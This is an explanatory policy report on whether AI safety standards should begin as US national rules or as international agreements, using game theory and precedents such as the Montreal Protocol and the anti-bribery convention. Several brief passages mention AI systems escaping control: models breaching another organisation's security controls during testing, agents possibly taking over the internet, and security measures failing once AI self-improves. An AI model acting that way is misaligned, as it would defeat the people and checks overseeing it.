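# AI safety standards from national rules to international agreement, and the role of the United States

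## What AI safety standards are and what it means for countries to coordinate on them

An AI safety standard is an agreed specification for measuring, limiting or reporting the risks of artificial intelligence. Some standards are voluntary and others are legally binding. The international debate mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of developers build these models, which can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating other programs.

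Definitions of frontier AI vary somewhat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence for governments, applies the term to particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with mostly Chinese contributors, also includes leading models in specialised fields and the software agents and robots that run on frontier models. It sets no fixed figure for computing power, whereas some rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Such a threshold is easy to state, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a count of training computation misses.

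### Why the risks cross borders

Companies often build a model in one country and offer it in many others, so it may harm people far from the regulators who could have acted. For example, an attacker in one country can use a model hosted in a second to break into computers in a third. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Services in healthcare, finance and other sectors around the world also depend on the same few models, mostly American and Chinese, so a single flaw can surface in all of them.

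Biological weapons raise the same problem with higher stakes, since an infectious disease made in one country can spread to others. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. That is a weaker result than finding that the models do help.

Loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence here is thinner, and Qiao and colleagues list it among the catastrophic risks whose triggering conditions researchers do not yet understand well. Smaller failures of control are concrete enough for companies to propose rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for one such rule on the company's behalf. If a model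 gets past another organisation's security controls during development or testing and reaches its protected systems, the developer would have to promptly notify that organisation, which could be in another country.

When countries set AI safety standards separately, a firm can move to the one with the loosest rules, and incompatible standards can split the market or weaken safety measures. But coordination requires governments to give up some freedom to experiment and to fit rules to local conditions, and talks among countries with different priorities can be slow. Bengio and colleagues set out both sides and leave open the question of where coordination is worthwhile.

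### Three things called standards

In engineering, a standard is a published document that defines terms, a procedure or a method of measurement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies in which national delegations write standards together. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the two bodies' joint subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, had published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but standards for measuring and testing models needed more work. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, while leading models improve from month to month. Compliance is voluntary unless lawmakers make a standard binding by referring to it in a regulation.

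A company commitment is a promise a developer makes about its own conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents that describe how a company will evaluate and control its most capable models. Most of these rest on if-then commitments, under which the company applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Newer promises are more collective. In September 2026 President Trump brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The same month, AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described plans for an industry organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.

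A legal requirement binds developers whether or not they agree to it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety duties for general-purpose models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the writing of technical standards to support the Act. In the United States, California's SB 53 sets transparency rules for safety frameworks and incident reports.

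The categories overlap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but companies sign it to help them comply with a binding law. More than two dozen had signed it by December 2025.

### One requirement in three forms

No one can apply a requirement such as "test a model for cyber capability before release" until someone decides what the test measures, what result counts as dangerous, who runs the test, and what happens to a model that gets a dangerous result.

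A technical specification would deal mainly with measurement. It would describe the hacking tasks, the software tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the tool access, the methods for drawing out a model's abilities and the checks on the results. These details can decide the outcome, because a model that fails a task on the first attempt with no tools may succeed on the tenth with the right ones. But two governments could use the same test and still disagree about which score should keep a model off the market.

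Company commitments set a threshold and a consequence for reaching it, and these differ greatly between companies. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks that developers had published by early 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can all rate a model's cyber capability "High" and respond differently. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls at "High", its level for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. At "Critical", for a model that could open unprecedented new routes, it halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Meta does not release a model that it rates "High", and stops development at "Critical". Microsoft requires further review and mitigations at either rating.

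AI developers also assess their own safety work. Outsiders have no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release, and there is no standardised external audit of whether companies keep to their frameworks.

A law has to cover all four matters, and proposals tend to be vaguest about testing. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Proposals also differ on what should happen when a model fails a test. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator can only advise and cannot block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on American aviation regulation, in which the government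 could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology called this "a sharply different answer".

Two government bodies already do some testing of advanced AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now also lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the presidential order that renamed AI "super intelligence". NIST says companies work with it voluntarily. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also tests advanced models. OpenAI says its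 testing partnerships with the two institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, though this is the company's account of its own products.

### Degrees of coordination between states

The loosest form of coordination is sharing information. One government tells another that a model has done well on a hacking test, or that a serious incident has occurred, and each decides alone how to respond. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is a current example. Nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

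Many countries lack much of what such a mechanism would need. Qiao and colleagues used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, and found that sharing risk information across borders was one of the most evident gaps. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and a government that does not hear about incidents at home has little information to pass on to other countries.

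Common test methods let countries measure the same thing while still drawing their own conclusions from the score. The Paris signatories also promised to work towards common methods, through shared evaluation tools and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results. They pointed to an existing international network of safety institutes as a place to make evaluations more comparable. According to NIST, CAISI and the UK institute have also worked together.

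Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's tests or approvals as meeting their own rules. If Britain and the United States had such an agreement for cyber testing, a developer whose model had been tested in Washington would not have to repeat the procedure in London. For frontier AI, OpenAI has proposed a step in this direction, a network of national institutions that "recognize trusted evidence" from one another. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is to write criteria that outside assessors can use to check conformity with standards. One obstacle is that recognition works best when each side has something official for the other to recognise. A voluntary evaluation by CAISI produces evidence that a foreign regulator might well trust, but it is not an American approval.

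Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same or compatible. In the cyber example, each legislature would require the same test and attach the same consequence to the same result. The EU AI Act is the leading example because it places one set of duties on developers across all member states. But the EU is unusual because its shared institutions can make law for its members. Countries outside it would have to align their laws by negotiation or copying.

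A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. If a treaty required the cyber test, a government that dropped it would break an obligation to the other parties as well as change its own policy. The Paris Declaration is a diplomatic statement and is not legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no capability tests for frontier models.

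This ranking by strength is rough. A treaty could require its members only to report incidents, and two countries with quite different laws can still recognise each other's tests.

### The claim that standards start at home and need an American push

Many people who want countries to agree on AI safety standards think national rules, above all American ones, have to come first. OpenAI has argued this repeatedly. On 9 September 2026, Lehane wrote that the United States needs "credible standards at home" if it is going to lead internationally. Twelve days later the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". OpenAI has a stake in this because it is one of the few developers that the standards would govern.

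It is also unclear what American leadership would aim to achieve. CAISI's published mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). A country could pursue both aims vigorously and still leave the rest of the world with weaker safety rules than it would otherwise have had.

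The view combines two claims, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that safety standards should start as national rules and then extend to other countries, allies first and rivals later. The second is that the United States must push for those standards abroad, because other countries could not bring about an effective agreement without it.

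## The argument for starting with national standards

The claim that safety standards should begin as national rules comes mostly from people who build frontier AI. They disagree about how strictly national rules must come first, and few have defended the claim at length.

### Who holds the position

In his essay of 9 September 2026, Lehane said OpenAI would press Congress for mandatory safety requirements, support state laws until Congress acted, develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, and advocate compatible standards abroad. His remark about credible standards at home comes near the end, and he did not argue for it. The closest he came to a reason was that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments did not trust the technology enough to adopt it. That reason is commercial as well as regulatory, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national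 AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller plan the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
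2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order" and that some might be much harder than others. He restated the plan on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the third step is for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries.

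Employees of the leading laboratories had already appealed to Washington in July. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 of them signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier at its launch, and the programmer Willison soon afterwards gave the number as 1,324. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior people were more likely to sign.

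The letter to Washington gives only limited support to national standards, because its signatories wanted the American government to act first but to build something international. They also disagreed about where to begin. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with "stronger domestic transparency", because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without information. His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

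The full argument for starting with national rules has five premises. Most frontier developers fall under American law. A government cannot credibly ask other countries for standards it does not require at home. It should try standards itself before asking others to adopt them. It needs domestic support for any agreement it signs. Its companies may need its permission before they can coordinate.

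### American law reaches most of the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American companies, so Congress could regulate them without negotiating with another government. Federal officials have already shown that they can restrict access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials determined that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

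The Institute for Law & AI objects that such interventions rely on "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. It wants legislation as soon as possible, so its criticism also supports passing a national law.

China is a larger difficulty. Brundage and Werner wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones some months later, and that export controls delay China's progress but do not prevent it. If American rules slow American developers, the time gained can last only about as long as the American lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

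The strength of that answer depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, a national standard can only be a first step. Even Amodei's year or two may be more than a lead of some months allows, so his plan depends heavily on the export controls.

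### Asking of others what one requires at home

Other governments can object when a country asks them to accept limits it has refused for itself. At the federal level, the United States relies largely on promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If American diplomats asked China to make safety testing mandatory, a Chinese negotiator could point out that no federal law requires it of American developers.

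Voluntary measures may not fill the gap. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A foreign government has even more reason to discount an inspection that the company could end at will.

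But powerful states do sometimes persuade others to accept rules that they do not follow themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while nearly all the others promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and other members have complained for decades that they have not done so. The double standard was possible, but the five lost some goodwill over it. A similar double standard on AI would be harder to impose on China, which has its own frontier developers, than on a country that depends on American chips and models.

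The premise that a good example persuades other governments is also not specific to the United States, since the European Union can already offer one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had made much of the law he wanted in August 2025. A defender of American rules might reply that an example persuades more when the government setting it gives up more, and that Europe gives up less by regulating because it has few frontier developers.

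A rival may doubt the motives of any country that sets the example. Brundage and Werner warned that if Beijing saw American leadership in AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety to catch up. Beijing would be more likely to see it that way if American officials presented their safety standards as a means to dominance.

### Trying a standard before exporting it

Most of what OpenAI's proposed federal regime needs in order to work "has yet to be built", as the Institute for Security and Technology put it, so a first version is likely to have faults. A national legislature can amend its own rule when it finds a fault, but correcting a rule that thirty governments have agreed to may require the consent of all thirty.

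American states can run smaller trials. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar safeguards and Congress later turns them into national law. Amodei wants the trials to continue after Congress acts. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

A company can also try out a rule before any government adopts it. Amodei has proposed that when a developer produces a much more capable model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland says his group's modelling suggests, with wide uncertainty, that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly as practice.

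The drawback of trying a standard nationally first is that it takes time. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could become able to take over the entire internet, if their abilities grew and their behaviour did not improve. If Congress took a year to pass a standard and regulators took another year to evaluate it, other countries would receive it only after that period had passed.

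A domestic trial also leaves out some of the hardest international problems. American inspectors who visit a laboratory in San Francisco learn little about inspecting one in Beijing, where the host government might not want them to see everything. Supporters of starting with national standards can reply that countries could share test methods and work on inspection during the trial. This is sensible, but it means abandoning the idea that the national stage must finish before the international one begins.

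### Getting an agreement through domestic politics

The political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* gives the standard account of how domestic politics limits diplomacy. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other while each also needs approval from its own legislature, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this approval a country's "win-set", and two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

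Suppose possible AI agreements were ranked from 0, for no restrictions, to 10, for a complete halt to development. If the United States could ratify anything up to 4 and China would accept nothing below 3, their negotiators could settle between 3 and 4. If the American limit fell to 2, no agreement would be possible, however skilled the negotiators were.

The US Constitution makes treaties especially hard to ratify. Two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. An ordinary law needs only a majority in each house and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote requirement there. A domestic standard could make a later treaty easier to ratify. If Congress had already required American developers to test their models, a treaty requiring the same tests would add little to their expenses, and they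 would have a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rule.

Congress has struggled to produce even an ordinary law on AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would displace state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and together they negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its cyber capabilities had motivated her. Amodei outlined his own principles for legislation at the end of November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

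An international agreement also needs the president's support, no matter how many senators would vote for it. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

The two-thirds rule is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because presidents conclude most international agreements without it, either on their own authority or with simple majorities in both houses. However, the next president can usually drop an agreement that rests on a president's authority alone.

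Putnam's main example fits the national-first view less well. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States, West Germany and Japan each promised economic policies that part of its government already favoured but had struggled to get adopted. The international bargain helped the officials who favoured these policies to win at home. AI legislation could follow the same pattern. Many opponents of a domestic law fear that China would pull ahead, and a Chinese promise to adopt the same rule would weaken that objection. In that case, Congress might pass a national standard only after an international deal was in sight.

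### Permission to coordinate

Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. The leading laboratories might break the law if they agreed to improve their models more slowly, even if their only motive was safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei thought governments needed only to allow the companies' safety talks, not take part in them.

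*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their evidence is public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, and two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that the decision to go ahead without one proves intent.

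The companies have had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. But the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", which it saw as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse".

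The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argued that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The content of the agreement matters because writing a common test for hacking ability is the sort of standards work that is routine in many industries, while promising each other to delay their next models directly limits what customers can buy.

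This premise supports a binding national standard better than it supports a waiver. The plaintiffs in California stress that no agency has compelled the companies' conduct. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the developers would be obeying a law and would not need a private agreement. Legislators would also set the length of the wait, which answers part of the complaint that the leading companies are protecting themselves.

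An American waiver would not protect American companies that sell in Europe from a competition case there. Constantin noted that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards among competitors covers sustainability. Even a pact among American companies might therefore need help from a foreign regulator.

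### A worked example with two countries

A simple game shows when a national law could lead another country to follow. Two countries each decide whether to adopt the same safety standard. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | The other country adopts | The other country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | 4 | 0 |
| **Stay out** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other country adopts. Adopting gives an average of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, and staying out gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Adopting is at least as good as staying out when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

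Suppose China puts the chance of American adoption at 0.5. It expects 2 from adopting and 2.5 from staying out, so it stays out, even though both countries would get 4 if they adopted together. Congress then passes a law, and China's estimate rises to 0.9. Adopting is now worth 3.6 to China and staying out only 2.9, so China adopts, although its payoff from each outcome is unchanged. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate once it is sure enough that the other will. The law works only if China expects it to last, so an executive order that the next president could revoke would raise China's estimate by less.

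The result depends on the payoff of 3 in the table for staying out while the other country adopts. If that payoff is 5 instead, staying out is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Adopting would match that only if p were 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison for the competing laboratories. If the United States adopts first in this case, China gets 5 by staying out and the United States gets 0.

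Enforcement can change this. If the adopting country can impose a penalty worth 2 on one that stays out, for instance by restricting trade, staying out yields 3 instead of 5, and the threshold is again 2/3. A side payment can also work. If the United States gave China benefits worth 1.5 for adopting, China would get 5.5 from adopting and 5 from staying out. The United States would keep 2.5, more than the 2 it gets when neither country adopts.

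The realistic numbers depend partly on the standard. Reporting incidents takes little effort, so a country gains little by avoiding a duty to do it. A rule that slows development gives a country that stays out a chance to pull ahead. Officials will value that chance highly if they expect AI to decide military power, and less if they mainly fear losing control of AI, because a loss of control would harm their own country too. Going first is therefore less risky with reporting and testing standards than with rules that slow development.

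The United States would have to choose without knowing how China sees these outcomes. Let q be the chance that China has the assurance-game payoffs and would follow an American law. Going first then gives the United States 4q on average. If neither country would otherwise adopt, doing nothing gives it 2, so going first is better only when q is above one half. But a score of 0 for adopting alone may be too low, since the standard would still make American models safer. If that outcome were worth 1, going first would be better when q is above one third.

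### Starting with an international agreement

People who want to start with an international agreement think the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation better. They argue that a national rule puts the country that adopts it at a disadvantage and leaves the danger in place, because developers elsewhere carry on. In their view, governments have to limit the development of the most dangerous systems everywhere.

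*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei, makes a version of this case. Its proposals include a United Nations General Assembly process on verification, the means by which one party to an agreement can check that another is complying. The institute also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central place in setting standards. Those countries would have little say if the United States wrote its standard first and exported it later. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) would go further and give the question to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of laboratories and national governments.

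Some critics also doubt that ordinary safety standards could contain the main danger. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who criticised the employees' letter for offering security measures and oversight as remedies. Soares thinks human security measures would be futile once AI systems began to improve themselves in earnest. If he is right, a national law consisting of such measures would achieve little at home and would not be worth exporting.

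The usual argument for starting with national standards is that a global agreement is much harder to reach than a national law. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes this view and is "comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation", though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. Even with an international agreement, most governments would have to pass national laws before they could enforce it against their own companies.

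### Working at both levels at once

Brundage and Werner argued in April 2025 that the United States should negotiate with China over shared dangers while still competing with it, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. They wanted talks to begin before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI, because they expected the situation to become more dangerous later.

Events have partly followed this approach. In November 2026, Amodei applauded White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in the same essay he was still sketching what a federal law might contain. A modest international arrangement was under way before Congress had settled a national standard. Amodei and Lehane are also closer to this approach than their talk of steps and of leading from home suggests, since Amodei allows his steps to overlap and Lehane's four lines of work run at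 the same time.

Domestic legislation and international negotiation can hinder each other. Legislators may delay a bill until they see what diplomats negotiate, while the diplomats wait to learn what Congress will accept. Negotiators who do not wait may promise something that Congress later rejects. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" because the government breaks its word unintentionally.

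### National rules that wait for others

Congress could also pass a standard that takes effect only once certain other countries have adopted an equivalent one. In the game above, this removes the outcome in which the United States adopts alone and gets 0 while China gets 5, because American developers would face no restriction until Chinese developers faced the same one. China would then get 4 by adopting and 2 by refusing, so it would do better to adopt, even with the prisoner's dilemma numbers. The scheme depends on verification, because China could still get 5 if it could adopt the rule on paper and secretly break it.

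The European Union made an offer of this type before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. It promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never moved to the higher target. A conditional AI law could also stay dormant, and until it took effect it would protect nobody, set no example and give regulators no experience. Legislators could reduce these losses by copying the European design, so that testing and reporting rules start at once and limits on the pace of development take effect only when other countries adopt comparable limits.

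Lifland would reverse the condition. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would accept the disadvantage of acting alone for a limited time to raise China's estimate of p. It would need to decide in advance how long to wait, because China could otherwise prolong the talks while its developers caught up.

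## Earlier cases in which a national rule came first

On several occasions, the United States has regulated its own companies and later persuaded other countries to adopt similar rules. The best-known cases concern chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bribery of foreign officials, and the capital that banks must hold. Standards for greenhouse gases, personal data and nuclear material developed in other ways.

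### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once widely used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. In 1978 it banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols. The ban cost little, as Sunstein (2007) pointed out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, and worried consumers had already cut their demand for sprays by more than half.

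The European Community was not persuaded by the American aerosol ban. It thought the science speculative, and it overtook the United States as the main source of CFCs. By 1982 some American delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known then what they knew now. The next year the United States began asking other governments to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they had already complied, but the talks still stalled.

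In 1985 scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits. Sunstein considers DuPont's reasons unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it had made progress on substitutes that it could sell abroad if other countries restricted CFCs too. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to countries that stayed out. The earlier American rules had given domestic firms a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. This is good evidence for starting with national rules, because the American rules changed what the companies wanted.

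The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that an international agreement to cut ozone-depleting emissions would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would have cost the same and brought benefits of $1,373 billion. In the terms of the two-country game, the United States gained from making the cuts whatever other countries did, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would not have worked for long, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, 49% with American cuts alone and 1.2% under the agreement. An American AI standard could lose its effect in a similar way if developers elsewhere came to build more of the leading models.

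The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals of costs and benefits poorly predict what the United States will do. DuPont's role gives this objection some support, because a large national benefit had not been enough while the main producer opposed a treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 came nine years after the aerosol ban. It required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut that the United States proposed and the freeze that Europe preferred. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years, and a fund that began with $400 million helped them comply. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% under the protocol.

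### Foreign bribery and the OECD convention

Investigations after the Watergate scandal found that American companies had been bribing foreign officials out of secret funds. The Justice Department's *Proposed Legislative History, International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* describes the political repercussions in Japan, Italy and Mexico. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made such bribes a crime. No other country had a law like it, and Germany and Britain let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

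American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. Business groups lobbied for changes, and in 1988 Congress weakened the law. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), the amendments allowed small payments to speed up routine official actions and made it harder to hold a company liable for bribes that others paid on its behalf. In the same legislation, Congress encouraged the president to negotiate a treaty at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

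The treaty came in 1997, twenty years after the American law. Some large companies, including General Electric, Boeing and Merck, had decided that anti-bribery rules were good for business and wanted stronger enforcement at home and abroad. Attitudes were also changing among their competitors. The head of IBM's Berlin office told reporters that most German businessmen wanted to end bribery but "just don't want to do it before any of the other countries" (Los Angeles Times, *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery*). This willingness to stop if others did fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma.

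For two decades, prosecutors had rarely enforced the domestic law. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counted 40 cases between 1977 and 1996 and 428 between 1997 and 2016. She argues that officials deliberately held back until other countries had accepted the principle, because American companies would have stopped supporting the law if it were enforced only against them. After 1997, prosecutors could also charge foreign companies, often with help from those companies' own governments. Foreign firms received seven of the ten largest penalties, the largest being $800 million against Siemens. A 2002 law against corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools, so the treaty does not account for the whole increase.

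Brewster's account complicates the case for starting with a national rule. The American law created the pressure for a treaty, but only the treaty made the law effective. If AI followed this pattern, Congress might pass a safety standard that regulators enforced only lightly as long as Chinese developers were not bound by it.

Enforcement has been uneven elsewhere too. When the treaty came up for ratification, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1998) warned that the treaty would be "a hollow exercise" if governments signed it only to deflect criticism. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated two of 47 leading exporters, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers. China has never joined the convention. In February 2025 President Trump paused American enforcement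 because he said it put American companies at a disadvantage, as businesses had complained in the 1980s. The Justice Department resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines.

### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, not the money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. But capital is expensive, so a bank with less of it can usually lend more cheaply.

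American regulators set explicit minimum capital ratios for all but the largest banks in 1981, and for the largest in 1983. By then Mexico and other countries were struggling to repay their debts to American banks. Congress passed a law that year that gave the regulators more power and told American officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital too. American bankers strongly supported the international part, because Japanese banks were expanding quickly with lower capital ratios.

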